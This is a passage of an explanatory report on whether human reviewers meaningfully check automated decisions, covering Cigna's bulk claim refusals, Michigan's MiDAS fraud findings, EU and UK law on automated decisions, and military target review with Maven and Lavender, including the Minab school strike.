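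Users who win a dispute often don't get the decision corrected. The centre's rulings are not binding, and of the more than 1,000 it had issued to the campaign groups, it knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. A user who wins by default may still have no account, and nobody outside the company has examined why the platform suspended it. One ruling did lead Meta to restore a Czech photographer's picture in March 2026, about three months after the photographer complained. But similar pictures could be removed for the same reason unless Meta also sent the result to whoever removed this one or corrected the software's training data.

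### The bank, the manager and the analyst

When wrong decisions cause serious harm, a regulator or court can penalise the organisation, the manager who designed the review, or the person who made the decision. U.S. Bank, which capped the number of alerts to match its staffing, paid $613 million in 2018. Two years later FinCEN fined Michael LaFontaine, its former chief operational risk officer, $450,000.

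The case against LaFontaine rested on what he knew and what he could have changed. Two subordinates had told him the monitoring system was inadequate because of the caps. Staff memos warned that the anti-money-laundering team was "stretched dangerously thin", and the bank's regulator had objected to the caps several times. He held the post from June 2012 to June 2014, according to Bethencourt's *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures*. An investigator on the team could not have reviewed alerts the software never raised, and had no say over how many it raised.

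The fine on LaFontaine was less than a thousandth of what the bank paid, but LaFontaine had to pay it personally. Shareholders pay for a corporate penalty, and the manager who saved money on reviewers may already have left with a bonus. Personal penalties make such savings less attractive to managers. They can also punish the wrong manager, since a compliance officer whose request for more staff was refused is in much the same position as an overworked analyst. They are fair only if investigators can establish who asked for what and who refused.

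The person who reviewed the case is usually the easiest to identify, because their name is on the decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. In her comparison, the human operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

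A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. US accident investigators criticised her but also found that Uber had done too little to make sure its drivers paid attention. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was at fault, but people are bad at the task Uber had given her, which was to watch a machine that rarely fails and take over within seconds when it does.

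The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses the crash in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) and warns against using supervisors as scapegoats. When a controller misses a critical alert, it argues, investigators should ask why there were so many alerts and whether the procedures gave the controller enough guidance.

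Reviewers still need some responsibility for their own work, or careless ones would have no reason to improve. A fair standard would compare each reviewer with colleagues who see similar cases at the same pace. In the worked example, ten reviewers who spent just under three minutes on each flag wrongly cleared one true case in ten, or 45 each a month. The manager who set that pace should have expected those misses and should answer for them. A reviewer who missed 150 under the same conditions would need to explain why they missed so many more than their colleagues.

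### What the law counts as human involvement

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions where a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

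The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who does nothing. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. A lender had refused a person a loan after SCHUFA scored how likely they were to repay. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the person could not have got a proper explanation from either company. The lender did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain a decision it had not formally made.

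By the same reasoning, a fraud alert could count as the decision if the analysts who receive it nearly always follow it. The court did not define "strongly", and a high approval rate alone would not show that the alert counts as the decision. The EDPS mentions an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases.

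The EDPS proposes a stricter approach, in which an organisation should presume that a system is making the decisions when people rely heavily on its recommendations. Its paper does not offer a legal interpretation. The paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer must have a way to intervene, the information needed to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the role.

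Between 2014 and 2019, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff also had the formal power to stop a wrong decision, but targets for the number of notices led them to issue notices without proper checks.

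The United Kingdom rewrote its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make more detailed rules. The act also allows most solely automated decisions as long as people can find out about them, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. British companies may therefore have less reason than EU ones to employ reviewers, whether nominal or real, before anybody complains.

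Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output and stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

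These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those embedded in products until 2 August 2028, according to another firm, VdA. Software that reads mammograms would normally have the later deadline, as part of a medical device. The act does not list content moderation as high-risk, and its entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection, so Article 14 will not generally cover flagged posts or bank alerts.

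### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had refused payment for more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna's PXDX software checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna accepts the test or treatment. If it is not, the claim goes to a company doctor for refusal. Former employees said that the doctors signed the refusals in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 took about ten seconds.

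One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 20,000 hours, or the work of 84 doctors over the same two months, using the hours assumed in the worked example.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine tests, and that refusing a claim did not deny anyone care because the patient had already received it. ProPublica could not establish how many claims the software approved.

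Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create the system, argued that reviewing every refusal by hand would be inefficient and that the list only identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse. That defence is reasonable if the codes on a claim are enough to decide whether a test was necessary. The case of Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, suggests they are not always enough. Cigna refused his claim for a $350 vitamin D test, although the test had confirmed a deficiency. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records did not show a previous deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the refusal seven months after the test.

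Cost explains why Cigna did not hire more doctors. Former executives said that refusing a claim in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Before the list existed, Cigna often paid such claims without looking at them. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, so a proper review of each claim would have cost more than it saved. Cigna also estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PXDX refusal, or about 890 appeals a year for this test.

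Doctors at Cigna were also under time pressure on more complicated cases. Targets in early 2022 gave them four minutes to review each request to approve treatment in advance, according to a later ProPublica article republished by the campaign group PNHP. Debby Day, a former medical director, said colleagues had told her they could not do those cases well in that time.

Patients sued Cigna rather than the doctors who signed the refusals. The signatures probably protected the company, because many states require a doctor to review a refusal on medical grounds. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of one lawsuit to go ahead. Courthouse News reported that he relied on Cigna's requirement that a medical director assess whether care was necessary. An insurer that had promised less review by doctors might have had a stronger defence. Cigna told the court that the lawsuits misunderstood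 how the process worked and when the company used it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages by August 2026, and two named plaintiffs remained, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Both sides proposed 29 October as the date for the plaintiffs' request to represent other customers as a class. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, more than five years after the refusals. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

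### Michigan's fraud findings

The recession after 2008 left Michigan's unemployment agency owing the federal government $3.8 billion, and state auditors thought the agency had overlooked millions in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). In October 2013 the agency began using a $52 million system called MiDAS to look for fraud among people claiming benefits. In many cases the system also issued the finding and the penalty. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked these conclusions (Bridge Michigan, 2024).

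The agency stopped issuing computer-only findings in August 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. An early review of some of them found that the system had been wrong 93% of the time, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The full results, published in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), were a little less extreme. They cover 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided alone and 44% of the 22,589 that had also gone to an investigator.

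In most of the reversed cases, the person had been overpaid benefits but had not intended to commit fraud, so the software had often correctly detected an overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. Intent is hard to infer from payroll data, and it determined whether someone only had to repay the money or also faced a fraud penalty.

The investigators seem to have helped, since their cases were reversed about half as often. But the agency did not choose at random which cases to investigate, so the two groups may have differed from the start. And 44% is a very high error rate for cases that a person had looked at.

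The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of the fraud cases with some staff involvement and reversed 6,872. In 72% of those reversals, the original finding had come from averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $1,300 a week for five weeks, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging the $6,500 over 13 weeks makes it look as though they earned $500 every week, including the weeks when they claimed benefits.

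Without the reversals caused by averaging, the reversal rate in these cases would have been about 13%. Staff who accepted the averaged figure would have repeated the software's mistake even if they had read the file carefully, taken more time or had a second reader trained on the same rule. The federal Department of Labor eventually disallowed averaging.

Some of these reversals may have cleared people who had claimed benefits while working. The agency reversed a finding based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, and many employers did not. In those cases, as with the default decisions at Appeals Centre Europe, the person won because the other side had produced no evidence. Someone accused of fraud should win when there is no evidence, but this makes the reversal rate an imperfect measure of error.

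The evidence from Michigan also includes a review of the cases that nobody appealed, which is missing for insurers and platforms. People had appealed only 4,955 of the fraud findings, about 7%. The agency reversed about 70% of the rest, so most of the people who had not appealed also had good grounds to. Administrative judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. Using that 41% as the error rate would have made the fraud findings seem much more reliable than they were.

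By the time the decisions were reversed, many people had lost wages, tax refunds or homes. The state refunded $20.8 million after the review. In January 2024, more than eight years after the computer-only decisions had ended, a court gave final approval to a further $20 million settlement (Michigan Attorney General, *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims*, 2024). About 3,000 plaintiffs shared it, according to Carr. The computer-only decisions had no human reviewer who could be held responsible. The state moved the head of the unemployment agency to "special projects" in 2017 (Associated Press, 2017). Four claimants who sued the contractors that built the system settled for $180,000 (InsuranceNewsNet, *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*).

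EU law did not apply to either organisation, but its tests show what difference a reviewer would have made.

| | Cigna's bulk refusals | Michigan, computer only | Michigan, with an investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a person decide? | A doctor signed | No | Yes, at least in part |
| What the person had to go on | No patient file, according to former staff | Nothing | The case, often with averaged wages |
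| Would it count as human involvement under Article 22? | Probably not | No | Probably |
| Share reversed when someone checked | Unknown | 85% | 44% |

A test of human involvement can identify a sham review like the one former Cigna staff described, but not a sincere reviewer who applies a bad rule, as Michigan's investigators did. The AI Act might not have covered either system, because it excludes software that only follows rules written by people, and a list of accepted diagnoses or a formula for averaging wages may fall under that exclusion. The GDPR applies to automated decisions whatever technology is used.

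### The records a review should leave behind

When people in Michigan challenged the fraud findings against them, their lawyers discovered that neither the agency nor the state could produce evidence to support the findings, according to Carr. Cigna's spreadsheets, by contrast, recorded how many refusals each doctor had signed and how fast. Without those records, the 1.2-second figure would never have come out. Anyone trying to reconstruct a decision and work out who should answer for it would need the following.

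| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The case as the reviewer saw it, with any score, marks or recommendation | Whether the reviewer had enough information |
| The software version, and the rule or threshold that produced the flag | Whether the software or the reviewer went wrong |
| When the reviewer opened each document and when they decided | Whether they had time to read it |
| The reviewer's decision, the reason, and any first opinion | Whether the machine changed the reviewer's mind |
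| Second readings, appeals and later outcomes, linked to the first decision | Whether the decision was right, and whether the reviewer ever found out |
| Cases that a cap, filter or backlog kept from reviewers | How many errors no reviewer could have prevented |
| Who set the threshold, staffing and time targets, and any warnings they received | Whether a manager should answer |

Organisations are least likely to keep the last two, because they concern the system's design rather than a particular case. They were decisive at U.S. Bank, where memos and committee minutes showed that managers had known what the alert caps were causing the bank to miss. If a file contains only the reviewer's name and decision, the reviewer will appear responsible whatever caused the mistake.

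Organisations also have to keep records until mistakes come to light. The AI Act will require them to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Six months would cover most card fraud and many disputes over posts, but a missed cancer can take three years to appear. US banks must keep suspicious activity reports and the supporting documents for five years. Content is harder to keep, because a platform that removes an illegal image or a private photograph may have good reason to delete it. But Appeals Centre Europe could not examine most account suspensions because it never received the offending post, and a platform that has deleted the post cannot defend its decision either.

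Detailed timings can expose rushed reviews, but they can also harm the reviewers they are supposed to protect, because managers can use them to demand faster work. Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared PXDX cases. An organisation could let auditors and courts see each reviewer's timings but give line managers only team averages. It would then need another way, such as the seeded cases described earlier, to find the occasional reviewer who approves everything unread.

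## How military targeting differs

Armed forces record what they attack and who approved it, but they classify most of those records. Public knowledge of how officers review targets identified by software therefore comes mainly from leaks, interviews, company demonstrations and investigations after serious failures. This evidence is much thinner than the research on mammograms or moderated posts, and many of the people who supply it have a stake in how others see the technology.

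### How officers review a nominated target

The best-documented system is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US military. It puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written intelligence on one map. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, image-recognition models find possible targets in live video and put a yellow box around each one, and analysts check the labels. In the same program, a user can then select a target, compare the aircraft or missiles that could reach it, order the strike and watch the result.

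The yellow box around a detected object is the military equivalent of a flag in content moderation or fraud detection. Confirming the box's label is only part of target validation, which checks that the nomination is correct and that an attack would be lawful. An analyst can correctly confirm that the box contains a pickup truck without knowing whether the driver is a fighter or a civilian.

Palantir says that a person still approves each target, but its customers decide how much happens automatically afterwards. Rozouvan, in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, describes an example the company gave in May 2026, in which the software sent an approved target straight to an aircraft's fire control computer and the pilot only had to release the missile. When targets are passed on this way, the approval may be the last time anyone looks at the evidence.

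The time available for that approval depends on the kind of target. Analysts prepare some targets, such as buildings and bases, in advance. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that the military has compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise the list, and reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can have software compare old and new satellite images.

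Other targets, such as a missile launcher on the move, appear during the fighting, and officers may have only minutes to decide. Albergotti's sources say the military's AI is mostly designed for these. So people have the least time to check the targets that software is most likely to have nominated.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to Defense One (2026). CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 13,000 targets struck by 6 April, an average of about 340 a day.

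Officers may not have checked 1,000 new nominations on the first day of the US strikes on Iran. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes resulted from months and sometimes years of planning, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*, so many of the targets must have been on a list long before the war. Public sources do not establish how many targets software proposed and how many it only helped to match with weapons.

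The number of people who reviewed targets for the Iran campaign is not public. Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* reports that AI apparently allowed about 20 people to do targeting work in Iran that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces this often-repeated comparison to exercises in 2023 and 2024, when a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the 2003 cell.

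As a rough calculation, 20 people who did nothing but review for a 12-hour shift could give each of 1,000 targets about 14 minutes. According to GZERO Media (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, says the system's capacity rose from 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 after it gained large language models. At 5,000 targets, the same 20 people would have just under three minutes for each, the hurried pace in the worked example. Manson also describes an army artillery targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target.

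### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian casualties, says at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media put the death toll at 182. The school had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard compound. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an internal military investigation had found the United States responsible.

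That finding is still not official. Investigators gave their report to Central Command in April, according to a CNN article carried by KEYT, and an official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and needed further study. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the report until after the midterm elections. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported that the Pentagon had still not released the findings more than three weeks after the vote.

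*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on leaks from officials involved in the review. Walls had separated the school from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Pentagon had since cut its civilian-harm staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike.

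Three people told CNN that the platform used to prepare targets had repeatedly displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected Maven itself to flag outdated records, but that it had not.

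Accounts conflict on AI's part in the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Albergotti's sources blamed the analysts who compiled the target list, and thought that software comparing satellite images might have caught the change. But *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school was on an AI-generated target list that lacked adequate human supervision.

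These accounts are partly compatible. People seem to have put a wrong entry in the database, and hurried staff may then have trusted software to catch an error it was not built to look for. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it. After the strike, the company added a Maven function that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to disqualify a target. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean the record was sound, they made the same kind of mistake as the mammogram readers who overlooked cancers the AI tool had not marked.

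*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. A 2015 strike killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and a 2021 strike killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Mistakes of this kind are possible without Maven.

### Earlier strikes with Maven

The software's role is clearer in a 2019 strike in Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi while three farm workers drove through a village about 300 metres away. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that it had harmed civilians, and it never released the results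 of a second review.

The software may have correctly detected a vehicle near the raid, but the commander still had to decide that the men in it were a threat. There is no public account of how the commander made that decision.

Shabibi also examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017. Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes in the two years before and 153 in the two years after, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The minimum number of civilian deaths rose from 25 to 79. Most of that increase came from the larger number of strikes, since deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, where looser rules applied. The figures therefore can't show that Maven made strikes more dangerous, but they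 don't support the claim that it made them safer.

### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. In a passage quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), one source said that reviewers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and usually spent about 20 seconds on each target, just long enough to check that the person was male.

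The magazine also reported that Lavender was wrong about 10% of the time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) mentions that the software might mistakenly pick someone who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a member's phone number. Checking that the target is male would not catch either error if the person was a man.

According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, the Israeli military says that Lavender's output is only advisory and that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. The article also cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official said it was "not feasible at all" for a person to review every AI-generated target.

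Both accounts could be true, because the military was describing its rules and +972's sources were describing what they did. The sources are anonymous, and it isn't clear how many officers worked this way or for how long. Logs of what each officer opened, and when, could settle much of the dispute, but the army has not published them. A later +972 Magazine article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, stressed that people had decided how to use the system.

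### Comparing the conditions for review

Civilian reviewers do well under certain conditions, which the table compares with those in military targeting.

| Condition | Breast screening | Card fraud | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns the truth | The programme, from further tests and later diagnoses | The bank, mostly from cardholders | Survivors and neighbours, and the attacker if it investigates |
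| Share of flags that are true | Known | Largely known | Not public, and perhaps unknown |
| Deception | None | Constant | Constant |
| Undoing a wrong action | Partly possible | Usually possible | Impossible for the dead |
| Cost of delay | Low over a few days | A held payment | Low for a building, high for a moving launcher |
| Outside inspection | Published studies and audits | Regulators, largely in private | Little, and often after long delays |
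| Reviewers' practice and feedback | Thousands of cases a year, with known outcomes | Daily cases, with outcomes in days or weeks | Exercises, and few confirmed outcomes |

An attacker usually learns quickly whether a strike destroyed its target. The attacker will find it much harder to establish whether the target was a headquarters or a family home, and the people who know may be dead. According to Klare, Maven can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. If those reports record only destruction, destroying the wrong building will count as a success.

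Minab became known because the victims were children at a school, and journalists had videos and satellite images. A man killed at home because he shared a militant's name would attract less attention. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the most important thing is whether anyone checks the answer afterwards.

Without such checks, nobody can calculate the share of nominations that are correct. The most widely quoted accuracy figure measures how well Maven identifies objects, such as telling a truck from a tree. Pentagon data published in 2024 put that accuracy at about 60%, and below 30% in bad conditions such as poor weather, compared with 84% for human analysts, according to Air Force Times. Even a perfect score would not establish that the truck belonged to an enemy. The figures are also old, and CSIS writes that Maven has improved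 dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024.

The military could estimate its error rate by investigating a random sample of strikes. By the rule of three, finding no wrong targets in a sample of 300 would still allow for up to 130 among the 13,000 struck in Iran. Investigations prompted by public outcry, like appeals, are a poor guide to how often mistakes happen.

Deception makes both detection and validation harder. Automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets in Ukraine because soldiers camouflage them, according to an interview in Air Force Times. Decoys cause false positives. Fraud teams also face opponents who adapt, but they learn about new tricks when cardholders complain. A targeting team that bombs a decoy may see only rubble and never discover the mistake.

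Because nobody can reverse a strike, approving a false flag does much more harm. If Lavender was right 90% of the time, the earlier rule would favour acting on an unchecked flag only if sparing a real militant did more than a ninth as much harm as killing a wrongly marked person. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else in the building. The closest thing to an appeal is a claim for the harm done, and the military that had attacked Barakat decided his.

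The cost of delay can justify a fast decision for some targets. Suppose a nomination has a chance *q* of being wrong, and another check would reveal the mistake with probability *d*. Let *H* be the harm of a wrong strike, *m* the chance that a real target gets away during the check, and *V* the military value lost if it does. Then the check reduces expected harm when

*q* × *d* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *m* × *V*

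If 1% of nominations are wrong, a check catches 80% of those errors, and half of the real launchers drive off during the check, then checking is worthwhile only if a wrong strike does at least 62 times as much harm as losing a launcher. If 10% of nominations are wrong, the threshold falls to about six times. Buildings don't move, so the share of real targets lost during a check (*m*) is close to zero and almost any check is worthwhile. The school in Minab had been visible on satellite images since 2018, so there had been years in which to check it, even if surprise mattered on the first day of the war.

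Secrecy prevents outsiders from estimating most of these quantities. The number of US strikes that used Maven is classified, according to Shabibi. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) reports that the satellite company Planet Labs withheld its images of the Middle East during the war at the US government's request. Banks are secretive too, but a regulator could read U.S. Bank's minutes and penalise it for their contents. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) points out that no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit or account publicly after a strike causes grave civilian harm.

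Reviewers in targeting cells also get less useful practice than mammogram readers. They can practise in exercises where the answers are known, but an exercise may not reproduce an out-of-date database or an enemy's attempts to mislead them. If investigations of real strikes take months and stay secret, the people who approved the strikes may never learn from their mistakes.

### The legal duty to verify each target

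A company can reasonably judge its moderation by its average error rate, since fewer errors harm fewer users, but the law of armed conflict applies to each attack separately. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is neither a civilian nor a civilian object. In case of doubt, they must treat a person as a civilian and presume that places normally used for civilian purposes, including schools and homes, are not in military use.

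The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, but the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Since 2023 the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has also required commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones. An officer who has two minutes before a launcher fires may lawfully do less checking than one who has watched a house for a month. The law therefore sets no minimum review time. It also doesn't treat every mistake as a violation, because it judges attackers on the information they had or could reasonably have obtained. An analysis of Minab in the legal journal Just Security discusses what follows legally when the intelligence behind a strike is wrong.

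Suppose one unit strikes 1,000 targets and ten are wrong, while another strikes 1,000 and 30 are wrong. The first unit has the lower error rate, but its ten mistaken attacks were probably unlawful if each target's file carried an unanswered warning that an analyst could have resolved in five minutes. The 990 correct strikes would not excuse them. The second unit's 30 mistakes might all have been lawful if no feasible check would have revealed them. A unit can also break the law without killing any civilians, if it attacks without checking and happens to be right.

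Even if Lavender was right about 90% of the people on its list, the reviewer still had to find out whether a particular man was a militant. If a phone record or a second source was available, failing to check it would be hard to defend, however accurate the list was.

The target at Minab seems to have been easy to check, because the school had had a public website for years, according to Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence was a failure to take all feasible precautions. Janina Dill, an expert on the laws of war at Oxford, told The New York Times that attackers must "verify the status" of what they target, and that failing to do so could break international law. The United States could answer that its analysts had no reason to doubt the entry, but that would be hard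 to defend if the platform did prompt them to check it again.

Averages still matter for deciding which tools to use. Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which can cause terrible accidents and still be safer than human drivers overall. If an army could show that one system led to fewer wrongful strikes than another, it would have a strong reason to adopt the first, but it would still have to verify each target.

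### Whether seconds prove a sham review

The 20-second review time that critics often cite doesn't by itself prove that nobody really reviewed the targets in Gaza. Expert mammogram readers take a median of 36 seconds and are still good at finding cancer. But those readers have the full images, constant practice and a programme that tracks outcomes. Another specialist usually reads the same images, and a positive decision leads only to more tests.

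The 20 seconds in Gaza may have been enough for the officers to check that the target was male. That check could not expose most of the errors that Lavender was likely to make, so spending ten minutes on it would hardly have helped. In Minab, an analyst could have studied the database entry for an hour without learning that the site was a school, but might have learned it from a few minutes with a recent satellite image.

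If a review took less time than reading the evidence would, it was a sham. A person who reads 250 words a minute needs two minutes for a 500-word summary, so an officer who approved it after 20 seconds can't have read it all. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed 50 refusals in ten seconds can't have read the evidence either, whatever the merits of the claims.

The spread of review times matters as well as the average. Mammogram readers spend much longer on a few difficult cases than on the rest. If targeting officers approved most nominations in 20 seconds but spent half an hour on the doubtful ones, their average would be low but their review might be sound. If they spent about 20 seconds on every nomination, they would not appear to be distinguishing easy cases from hard ones.

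Finally, a commander who signs off on a planned target in 20 seconds may be relying on a thorough file that other people spent days preparing. Such a quick approval is much harder to defend when the nomination came straight from software, because those 20 seconds may have been the only human review.

### The military's case for faster targeting

US commanders say that people make every decision and that AI helps them make better ones. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that the tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can "cut through the noise". Several specialists also vet planned targets, so much of the Iran campaign does not fit the public image of one officer approving a stream of suggestions.

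Several people checking the same file may all make the same mistake. Five specialists relying on the same outdated database entry would do little better than one, much as Michigan's investigators repeated the software's error by using the same averaged wages.

Some evidence supports the claim that faster sorting frees time for judgement. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before this technology staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If preparing one target took 100 hours of staff time, split in those proportions, and software cut the gathering from 97 hours to about ten, a team could prepare the same number of targets and spend 90 hours analysing each one instead of three. It could also keep the analysis at three hours and prepare nearly eight times as many targets.

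The tenfold rise in the number of targets suggests that the US military used much of the saving to produce more targets. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told O'Connor that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Bank managers faced a similar choice when they capped alerts to match what their staff could review, but the banks left cases unread, while the military risks striking targets that nobody has examined properly.

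Volume can also lower the quality of nominations. In July, Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that US forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets in Iran. If an army wants to keep striking at the same rate after that point, it has to accept weaker candidates, much as a fraud team with a fixed daily quota has to investigate weaker alerts on a quiet day. In both cases a smaller share of the flags is correct, and reviewers used to approving most of them may not adjust.

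Software might also help catch mistakes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, some targeting experts want software that automatically compares targets with public services such as Google Maps and flags anomalies for a person to check. Such a check could have found the school in Minab because it would use information from outside the military's database. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces don't get features that prevent civilian harm because they rarely ask for them.

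### Automation bias in security settings

Even with enough time, officers may defer to the software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested this tendency in 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had to identify aircraft, some with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty, overconfidence and whether the adviser was described as highly tested also affected the results.

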